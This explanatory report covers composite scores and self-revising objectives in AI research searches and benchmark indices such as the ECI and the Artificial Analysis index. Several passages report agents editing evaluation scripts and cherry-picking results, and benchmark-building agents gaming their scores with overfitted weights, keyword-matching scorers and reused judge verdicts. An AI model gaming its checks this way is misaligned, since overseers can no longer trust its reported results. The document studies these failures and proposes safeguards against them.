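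The choice of curve greatly changes the prediction. If the computation required grows with the square of N, it rises 39-fold between 320 and 2,000 variables. If it doubles with every 100 variables, it rises more than 100,000-fold. Design 247 is the solver mentioned earlier that had run only on puzzles of up to 320 variables. A power law fitted those results almost perfectly (R² = 0.9985), so the objective gave almost no weight to the exponential prediction and ranked the design second, above design 340. The consensus ranked it 172nd.

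The expert's objective still ranked the full set of designs much as the consensus did, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two rankings. But a search depends mostly on the top of the ranking, where misjudging a single design can do the most damage.

### Fixed objectives compared with the consensus

Zhang and colleagues ran further searches with different objectives to see whether the consensus also improves the search. They compared the searches by reach, the largest tested size at which a solver solves more than half of 100 puzzles within a fixed number of steps. Each tested size is about 1.4 times the previous one. Every run started from a solver with a reach of 453.

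| Objective | New designs | Reach after 56 designs | Final reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full consensus | 166 | 905 | 1,280 |
| Consensus without the meta-agent | 166 | 905 | 905 |
| Expert's objective, first run | 166 | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Expert's objective, second run | 166 | 640 | 640 |
| Fixed objective written by a language model | 62 | 905 | 905 |
| Share of puzzles solved at 320 variables | 62 | 453 | 453 |
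| Average logarithm of the steps, two runs | 62 and 57 | 453 | 453 |

The original search with the full consensus had reached 1,810, but it combined work from several earlier searches and produced many more designs, so comparing it with these runs would not be fair.

The two expert runs used the same fixed objective, but one was the best run and the other was among the worst long runs. The consensus run ended halfway between them in the test sequence, where the sizes 640, 905, 1,280, 1,810 and 2,560 are consecutive. With only one consensus run and two very different expert runs, the experiment cannot show which objective usually leads to a better solver. It also cannot show that the meta-agent helps, because the run without it ended only one size below the run with it, a much smaller gap than that between the two expert runs.

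The first expert run also produced the fastest solver in the study, which needed 68,000 steps at 1,810 variables, compared with 125,000 for design 340. The flaw that put design 247 near the top of the ranking therefore did not prevent a very good result, although it might explain a bad result in another run.

Some of the failures can be understood without repeating the experiment. An objective based on puzzles with 320 variables stops distinguishing between solvers once they all solve those puzzles, so the search could not favour a solver that could handle more variables. A capped sub-score has the same fault. The case for the consensus rests mainly on its correcting failures like this one, and much less on the size of the puzzles its solvers could handle.

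### How changing objectives can go wrong

Weighting by agreement assumes that the objectives make different mistakes. Suppose 23 of 42 objectives share an error and the other 19 are sound. Two objectives have a τ of 0.9 if they are in the same group and 0.3 if they are not. Each flawed objective agrees closely with 22 of the 41 others, so its median τ is 0.9. Each sound one agrees closely with only 18, so its median τ is 0.3. The flawed objectives make up 55% of the total but get 78% of the weight.

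Zhang and colleagues found a similar concentration in their own system. A group of 23 objectives, linked by correlations of at least 0.7, held 74% of the weight before the meta-agent's adjustments and 90% after. This group may well have been right, as it includes objectives that reward proven performance on large puzzles. But agreement alone does not show that it was right, because objectives written by one language model are likely to share errors. The meta-agent is a weak check because it uses the same model.

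A changing objective can also shift gradually towards what is easy to achieve. If an objective's weight is multiplied by 0.9 each round, it halves in about seven rounds, even if nobody has decided that the objective matters less. If later objectives reward what the current candidates already do well, the score rises without any improvement in the research. Postponing a hard requirement can be reasonable, as when SAGA in semi-pilot mode raised antibiotic activity before it added strict chemical constraints. But in its early rounds, a search that never returns to the requirement would look the same as one that does.

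The danger is greatest if the agent that produces the results can also change how the system scores them. In preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues saw agents drift from the goal, edit the evaluation scripts and select favourable results. The researchers do not say how often this happened. In the main study, they gave each agent a fixed role and limited which files it could change.

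### An agent that searches for its own weights

*EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents can build a score when they have something reliable to compare it with. The researchers asked agents to create a small, cheap benchmark that ranks language models in the same order as an expensive one. Each agent saw the expensive benchmark's scores for seven models. The researchers hid three more models until the end, when they collected new answers from all ten. The main measure was the share of model pairs that the cheap benchmark put in the right order, and guessing would score about 0.50.

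One agent, GLM-5.2, built a composite score to reproduce the ranking on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The score combined the results of running the code, an AI judge's verdict and a check of the answer's structure. The agent tried seven sets of weights and chose 55%, 20% and 25%, which ordered 75% of the visible pairs correctly. It then added a second judge, tried eight more sets and chose 45%, 30% and 25%, which also ordered 75% correctly.

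On new answers, the finished benchmark correctly ordered only 0.55 of the visible pairs and 0.571 of all pairs. The reported figures imply that there were 20 visible pairs, so the scores of the seven sets of weights, which ranged from 0.60 to 0.75, differed by at most three pairs. Choosing the best set therefore largely fitted the weights to chance. The agent also changed other parts of the benchmark during the search, so the weights may not account for the whole drop.

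Other agents fitted the visible scores even more closely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found nine tasks that ranked the visible models well and added 31 on which all of them scored the same. During construction, its benchmark ordered 90% of the visible pairs correctly. This fell to 55% on new answers, and to 31.8% for pairs that included a hidden model. GPT-5.4 wrote a scoring program that looked for keywords and certain answer lengths. The program gave high scores even to an empty function that the researchers had padded with the right words.

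Across five agents and two expensive benchmarks, the share of pairs of new answers ordered correctly ranged from 0.405 to 0.689. These agents had real reference scores to aim at. A research agent that writes its own objective usually has none, so it could make the same mistakes without any sign of them.

### Checks that the search cannot change

The studies above use different safeguards, and each leaves a gap.

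| Safeguard | Example | Problem it can reveal or prevent | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outside criterion | Reach, in the study by Zhang and colleagues | A rising score without better results on large puzzles | Qualities outside the criterion, such as speed on other kinds of puzzle |
| New answers and hidden models | The benchmarks tested by Zhu and colleagues | Weights fitted to the visible data | Scoring programs that do not judge the new answers afresh |
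| Laboratory tests | SAGA's compounds and nanobodies | Candidates that are good only in software | Too slow and costly to guide every step |
| Human approval of objectives | SAGA's co-pilot mode | Drift away from the original goal | Errors that the experts share with the system |
| Restricted access to files | The four agents of Zhang and colleagues | Edited evaluation scripts | Poor objectives written by an agent with permission to write them |

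A benchmark built by Claude Opus 4.7 had the gap described in the second row. It stored some of its AI judge's verdicts under the names of the task and the model, so it could apply old verdicts to the new answers that Zhu and colleagues collected. Somebody therefore has to read the scoring code as well as test it on new data.

A fixed outside criterion is the most useful of these for a search that rewrites its own objectives, because its results don't depend on the current objectives. Without one, scores from before and after a change of objective are hard to compare. The criterion doesn't have to be good enough to steer the search. Reach, for example, takes only a few values and ignores speed, so it would be a coarse guide for individual edits, but over a hundred designs it can still show whether the solvers are getting better at large puzzles.

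The criterion is less useful if the search can optimise for it. Zhang and colleagues gave the objective agent the schedule of puzzle sizes and step budgets on which reach depends, and many of its later objectives reward reach directly. This guidance was sensible, but it meant that reach was no longer an independent check on the consensus runs. The new puzzles were a better check, and the puzzles without a hidden solution were better still, since they revealed a weakness that did not show up in reach.

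Consulting the held-out average often has a similar effect. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a version that measured this average repeatedly during a single run and adjusted the targets to raise it. This saved a lot of computing, but because the average now influenced the training, they would have needed another measure to judge the result independently.

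## Comparing composite scores over time

A higher composite score does not by itself show that a research group's automated systems produced better results this year than last, because the score can also rise when the scale, weights, tests or grading change. Even a small technical change can raise it. In September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis raised the time limit in one of its coding tests from 60 to 300 seconds because slow but correct programs had been failing, so the same model could score higher after the change.

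### Scales that depend on the best result

Suppose a builder divides every raw result by the best known result. A raw result of 60 scores 0.75 while the best is 80, but the same result scores 0.60 once another system reaches 100. The table compares three ways to treat the upper bound.

| Upper bound | Result of 60, year 1 | Result of 60, year 2 | Best result, year 1 | Best result, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
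| Fixed at 80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Rescaled each year | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past scores recalculated with 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Rescaling each year shows how far a result is behind the best of its time, but it hides all progress by the leader. The other two methods allow comparisons between dates. Fixed bounds don't change published scores, provided the builder doesn't cap them at 1. Recalculation keeps every score between 0 and 1, but it changes old scores and sometimes old rankings.

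For example, suppose two results from year 1 have raw values of 60 and 80 on one measure. They score 0.60 and 0.38 on a second, equally weighted measure whose bounds are fixed. With an upper bound of 80 on the first measure, their composites are 0.675 and 0.690, so the second result leads. With an upper bound of 100, the composites are 0.600 and 0.590, so the first result leads. Raising the bound has the same effect on the ranking as giving the first measure less weight.

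### Performance and weights

Suppose the scales are fixed, and between two dates a system's accuracy sub-score rises from 0.50 to 0.70 while its robustness sub-score falls from 0.70 to 0.55. Whether the system counts as better then depends on the weights.

| Weights (accuracy, robustness) | First date | Second date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.560 | 0.655 | +0.095 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.640 | 0.595 | −0.045 |

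If the builder uses the weights (0.3, 0.7) at the first date and (0.7, 0.3) at the second, the published score rises from 0.640 to 0.655. Let w and s be the old weights and sub-scores, and w′ and s′ the new ones. The change in the composite S then has two parts:

S′ − S = Σ w(s′ − s) + Σ (w′ − w)s′

The first part, −0.045, is the change in performance at the old weights. The second, +0.060, is the effect of switching weights. The system got worse by the builder's original standard, and the published score rose by 0.015 only because the weights changed.

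This calculation uses base-period weights, those of the first date. With current-period weights, those of the second date, performance contributes +0.095 and the switch −0.080. Price statisticians call the two approaches Laspeyres and Paasche indices. Averaging them gives +0.025 for performance and −0.010 for the switch, but hides that the system improved under one set of weights and got worse under the other. Publishing both results is more informative. If every sub-score had risen, both would have shown an improvement.

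With more than two dates, a builder can use chain-linking, which means calculating the change between each pair of neighbouring dates with weights from that period, then adding up the changes. Each link needs only the components that exist at both of its dates, so the builder can drop old components and add new ones over time.

The total can drift, however. Suppose that at a third date the sub-scores and weights return to their original values. With the weights from the start of each link, the first link contributes −0.045 and the second −0.095. The chained score falls from 0.640 to 0.500, even though the system is back where it began, because the measure that falls in each link has the larger weight at the start of that link. With the weights from the end of each link, the chained score would rise to 0.780. Averaging the two sets of weights removes the drift in this round trip, but not always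 in longer ones. Builders can check for drift by comparing the first and last dates directly, if they still have the data.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Chain-linking works only if neighbouring dates share components. AI benchmarks quickly become obsolete, so two models released years apart may share none. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, therefore estimates the capability of all models at once. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The ECI scores AI models rather than research results, but a laboratory could link successive tests of its research systems in the same way.

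The formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. The same rise takes about 35 points on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08.

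Suppose model X took only an old benchmark, model Z took only a new one, and both scored 50%. Model Y took both benchmarks and scored 90% on the old one and 20% on the new one. If both slopes are 0.10, the formula puts Y 22.0 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 13.9 points below the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore 35.8 points harder, and Z is 35.8 points more capable than X, even though their raw scores are the same.

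The link is fragile when a shared score is close to the limit. If Y had scored 95% on the old benchmark, the gap between X and Z would be 43.3 points. Partly for this reason, many overlapping results help, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

Epoch AI uses a Bayesian model to estimate all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, which gives a range of plausible values for each. The data determine only relative positions, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The next table shows some values from Epoch AI's 1 September 2026 data.

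| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Anchor |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI score of 174, at the upper edge of the range implied by the September trend (about 164 to 174). Comparisons with older tables are only approximate because the ECI recalculates past scores. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can slightly change a model's score even if its own results have not changed.

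The index has no nominal weights, but its formula and Epoch AI's assumptions about noise imply that the information in a score is roughly proportional to α²p(1 − p), where p is the expected score. At the same level of noise, a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI counts almost seven times as much as one like WeirdML. A benchmark on which a model scores 95% counts about a fifth as much as one on which it scores 50%. Benchmarks therefore lose influence gradually as they saturate, without anyone having to remove them.

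These results depend on the strong assumption that each benchmark's difficulty and slope stay the same over time. This assumption fails if the benchmark's answers leak into training data. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that the index then overestimates their models.

The formula also assumes that a single capability explains all scores. A model with a higher C must have a higher expected score on every benchmark, so the index cannot represent a case where one model is better at mathematics and another is better at software. For example, most people do well on ARC-AGI's puzzles and poorly on graduate-level science questions, while many language models have done the opposite. A specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is excellent in its field. For this reason, Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software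 engineering.

The distances between scores depend on the assumptions too. If someone stretched the upper part of the capability scale and changed the curves to match, the statistical model would fit the data equally well. The essay *General capability* makes a similar criticism, comparing the ECI with IQ. The spacing matters for one of the index's main findings, that the best reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best models of the earlier kind. The earlier models in that comparison score from 126 to 138 and the reasoning models from 137 to 162. The two groups hardly overlap, so the finding that progress sped up depends on how the formula spaces the upper and lower parts of the scale.

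A similar problem appears in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which found that prices for AI services, adjusted for model capability, fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for possible contamination barely changed the ranking of models (an agreement of 0.998) but changed the annual price trend by 0.49 log points, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that a trend is reliable.

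### Versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a more conventional composite, is a weighted average of several evaluations with published weights. Artificial Analysis often changes both the evaluations and the weights. The Decoder reported that the top score dropped from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came out in January 2026. The changes became more frequent after that release.

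| Version | Date | Main changes | Weight on private tests or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June 2026 | More weight on tasks for AI agents, three upgraded evaluations | 20% |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | Two new evaluations, one saturated evaluation removed | 40% |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Two new evaluations, three upgraded, three removed | 60% |

By version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, none of the nine evaluations in version 4.1 remained in its original form. One model's June score and another's October score therefore have no test in common, although both are called Intelligence Index scores.

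The same models also scored quite differently under neighbouring versions. The table compares scores from a 7 June 2026 snapshot in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) with those Artificial Analysis (2026) published for version 4.1 nine days later.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 |
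| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |

All five scores fell, but Gemini and MiniMax lost about twice as much as the top two, so adding a constant to the new scores cannot make the two versions comparable. Adding 5.4 points to every new score would keep Claude Opus 4.8 level, but Gemini would still seem to have lost almost 6 points in nine days. The totals also don't show how much of each fall came from the new weights and how much from harder tests. Separating the two requires combining the old test results using the new weights, as in the calculation with accuracy and robustness.

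Version 5.0 greatly widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download). According to Artificial Analysis, it was 3 points in version 4.3 and 12 in version 5.0. (It counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, though the developer had not yet released the weights.) Two evaluations introduced or revised in version 5.0 account for about 7 of the 12 points. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Kimi by 68% to 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult exam questions with a weight of 10%, and by 59% to 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks with a weight of 15%. The new tests may well be better measures, but the wider gap doesn't show that open models fell behind during October.

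Even removing easy questions changes the scale. The index uses only 40 of the 70 questions in CritPt v2, a physics evaluation, because seven leading models always solved the other 30. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 72% to 61% on those 40. If both models solved all 30 removed questions, the lead on the full set would be about 6 points instead of 11. The shorter test separates the leaders better, but each percentage point represents fewer questions.

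One component of the index, AA-Briefcase, tests office work using Elo ratings. These depend on how often one model's work beats another's, so new models can change the ratings of old ones. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when the model enters the index and converts it to a sub-score with fixed bounds. This keeps published totals stable, but it means comparing ratings that were set on different dates and against different sets of models.

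### Pass marks and dated anchors

Benchmark builders usually replace a benchmark when it stops separating the best models. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argue that the scoring is often at fault and that the tasks could still rank models. Most benchmarks for AI agents record only whether an agent passed each task, which loses information in two ways.

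First, a pass or fail is too coarse to measure small differences. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the largest gap between adjacent agents in the top ten is 1.4 percentage points, but the benchmark has only enough tasks to reliably detect gaps of about 6.3 points or more. Errors in the tests are also larger than the gaps, since stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. More tasks or better tests would help.

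Second, a pass mark gives no credit for going beyond it. Dong and colleagues used ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, to compare pass marks with a graded score. Under each scoring method, they counted the tiers among the top ten models, where a tier is a group of models whose scores don't reliably differ.

| Score | Tiers, models up to 2025 | Tiers, later models | Models up to 2025 with zero on every task |
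|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark tuned to the models up to 2025 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Clipped log-ratio | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Raising the pass mark to the winner's level separates some newer models but gives most older ones zero, so it cannot show progress between the two periods. The clipped log-ratio covers both. For a measured quantity J, such as a speed-up or contest score, it is

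s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

J_base is a baseline result and J_ref is a strong reference result, both frozen and dated. G is a validity gate that equals either 1 or 0. The task scores are then averaged.

The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score should not depend on the unit of J, so it can use only the ratio of J to the baseline. Credit should also add up, so that a twofold improvement followed by a threefold one earns as much as a sixfold improvement. If the score is continuous, only multiples of the logarithm satisfy both. The next table applies the formula to a program that the reference solution makes twice as fast.

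| Speed-up | Pass/fail | Linear score | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 15 | 3 |

Capping each task's score at 3 keeps any one task from dominating the average. Without the cap, a task on one code-optimisation benchmark whose reference solution improved speed by only 0.1% would have supplied a third of the total score. A 3 on one task can still make up for zeros on two others.

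Dated anchors also make revisions easier. If a later version raises the reference speed-up from 2 to 4, every unclipped score on that task halves, so anyone can convert old scores. Clipped scores can't be converted, because speed-ups of 8 and 16 both scored 3 but should now score 1.5 and 2. The builder therefore needs to keep the raw measurements. For running times, the builder also needs to keep the baseline and reference programs, because a faster computer changes the times.

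Graded scoring does not always help. On MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions, medals separated the top ten into four tiers, while the graded score separated them into only three. Many tasks also have no quantity to grade. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a number with a threshold. The finding about pass marks rests mainly on ALE-Bench, where Dong and colleagues had to estimate many release dates. An agent can also game a quantity, so the gate has to be strict.

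They leave cost out of the score and report it as a separate axis. When they combined quality and cost on ALE-Bench, the ranking of later models correlated at −0.35 with their contest ratings, so the combined score mostly ranked models by how cheap they were. Varying the exchange rate between quality and cost from 0.5 to 2 also changed the order of 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs.

Another reason to keep cost separate in comparisons over time is that a composite that includes it will rise if a provider halves its prices, even though the research is no better. Cost trends also depend on the unit. Zhu found that while prices per token were falling, the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models used more tokens.

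### Stable or revised weights

Stable weights make scores comparable, but they also give optimisers a lasting target. A developer who knows that a component will keep a weight of 15% for years can look for easy ways to raise it, and a research system that optimises the same score for months has more time to find substitutions. Revising the weights limits how long these methods work, but it also makes it hard to tell progress from a change of standard. A developer who can predict the revisions can also prepare for them.

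In September 2026, Artificial Analysis said it had held back updates to keep its index stable during several major model launches, but then brought some forward because models were improving so quickly. It also said it was using more private tests, in part to prevent gaming.

If a test has leaked or become too easy, the builder of a composite can replace the test's questions without changing the weights. If people's priorities have changed, new weights are justified, but the resulting change in scores is not progress. A builder can therefore publish the revised composite alongside a second series that keeps the old weights. Artificial Analysis did something similar when it launched a Progress Index along with version 5.0. The Progress Index uses item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale.

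To keep scores comparable when the tests change, the builder needs to run and report both versions for a period. The systems tested on both should cover a wide range, because scores fell by very different amounts from model to model between versions 4.0 and 4.1. A few systems can be enough. Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an older half and a harder newer half and linked them by re-running three reference agents. This was almost as accurate as re-running every old model, with a difference of 1 to 3 points.

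If too few models are scored under both the old and new versions of a composite, users can't track progress across the change. Raschka (2026) maintains a gallery of AI models that shows scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 side by side, with the date of each snapshot. In early November 2026, only 15 of the 87 models with a matching page had a version 5.0 score. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, switched to the ECI that month because only the newest models had been re-scored under version 5.

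Linking errors also accumulate. If each revision adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the total error after eight revisions has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. The Artificial Analysis index had eight revisions between June and November 2026, counting minor ones. A builder can avoid this by running the reference systems on both the first and latest versions, which requires keeping the old tests and choosing systems that will still be available. Open-weights models are a safer choice than models that a provider can withdraw.
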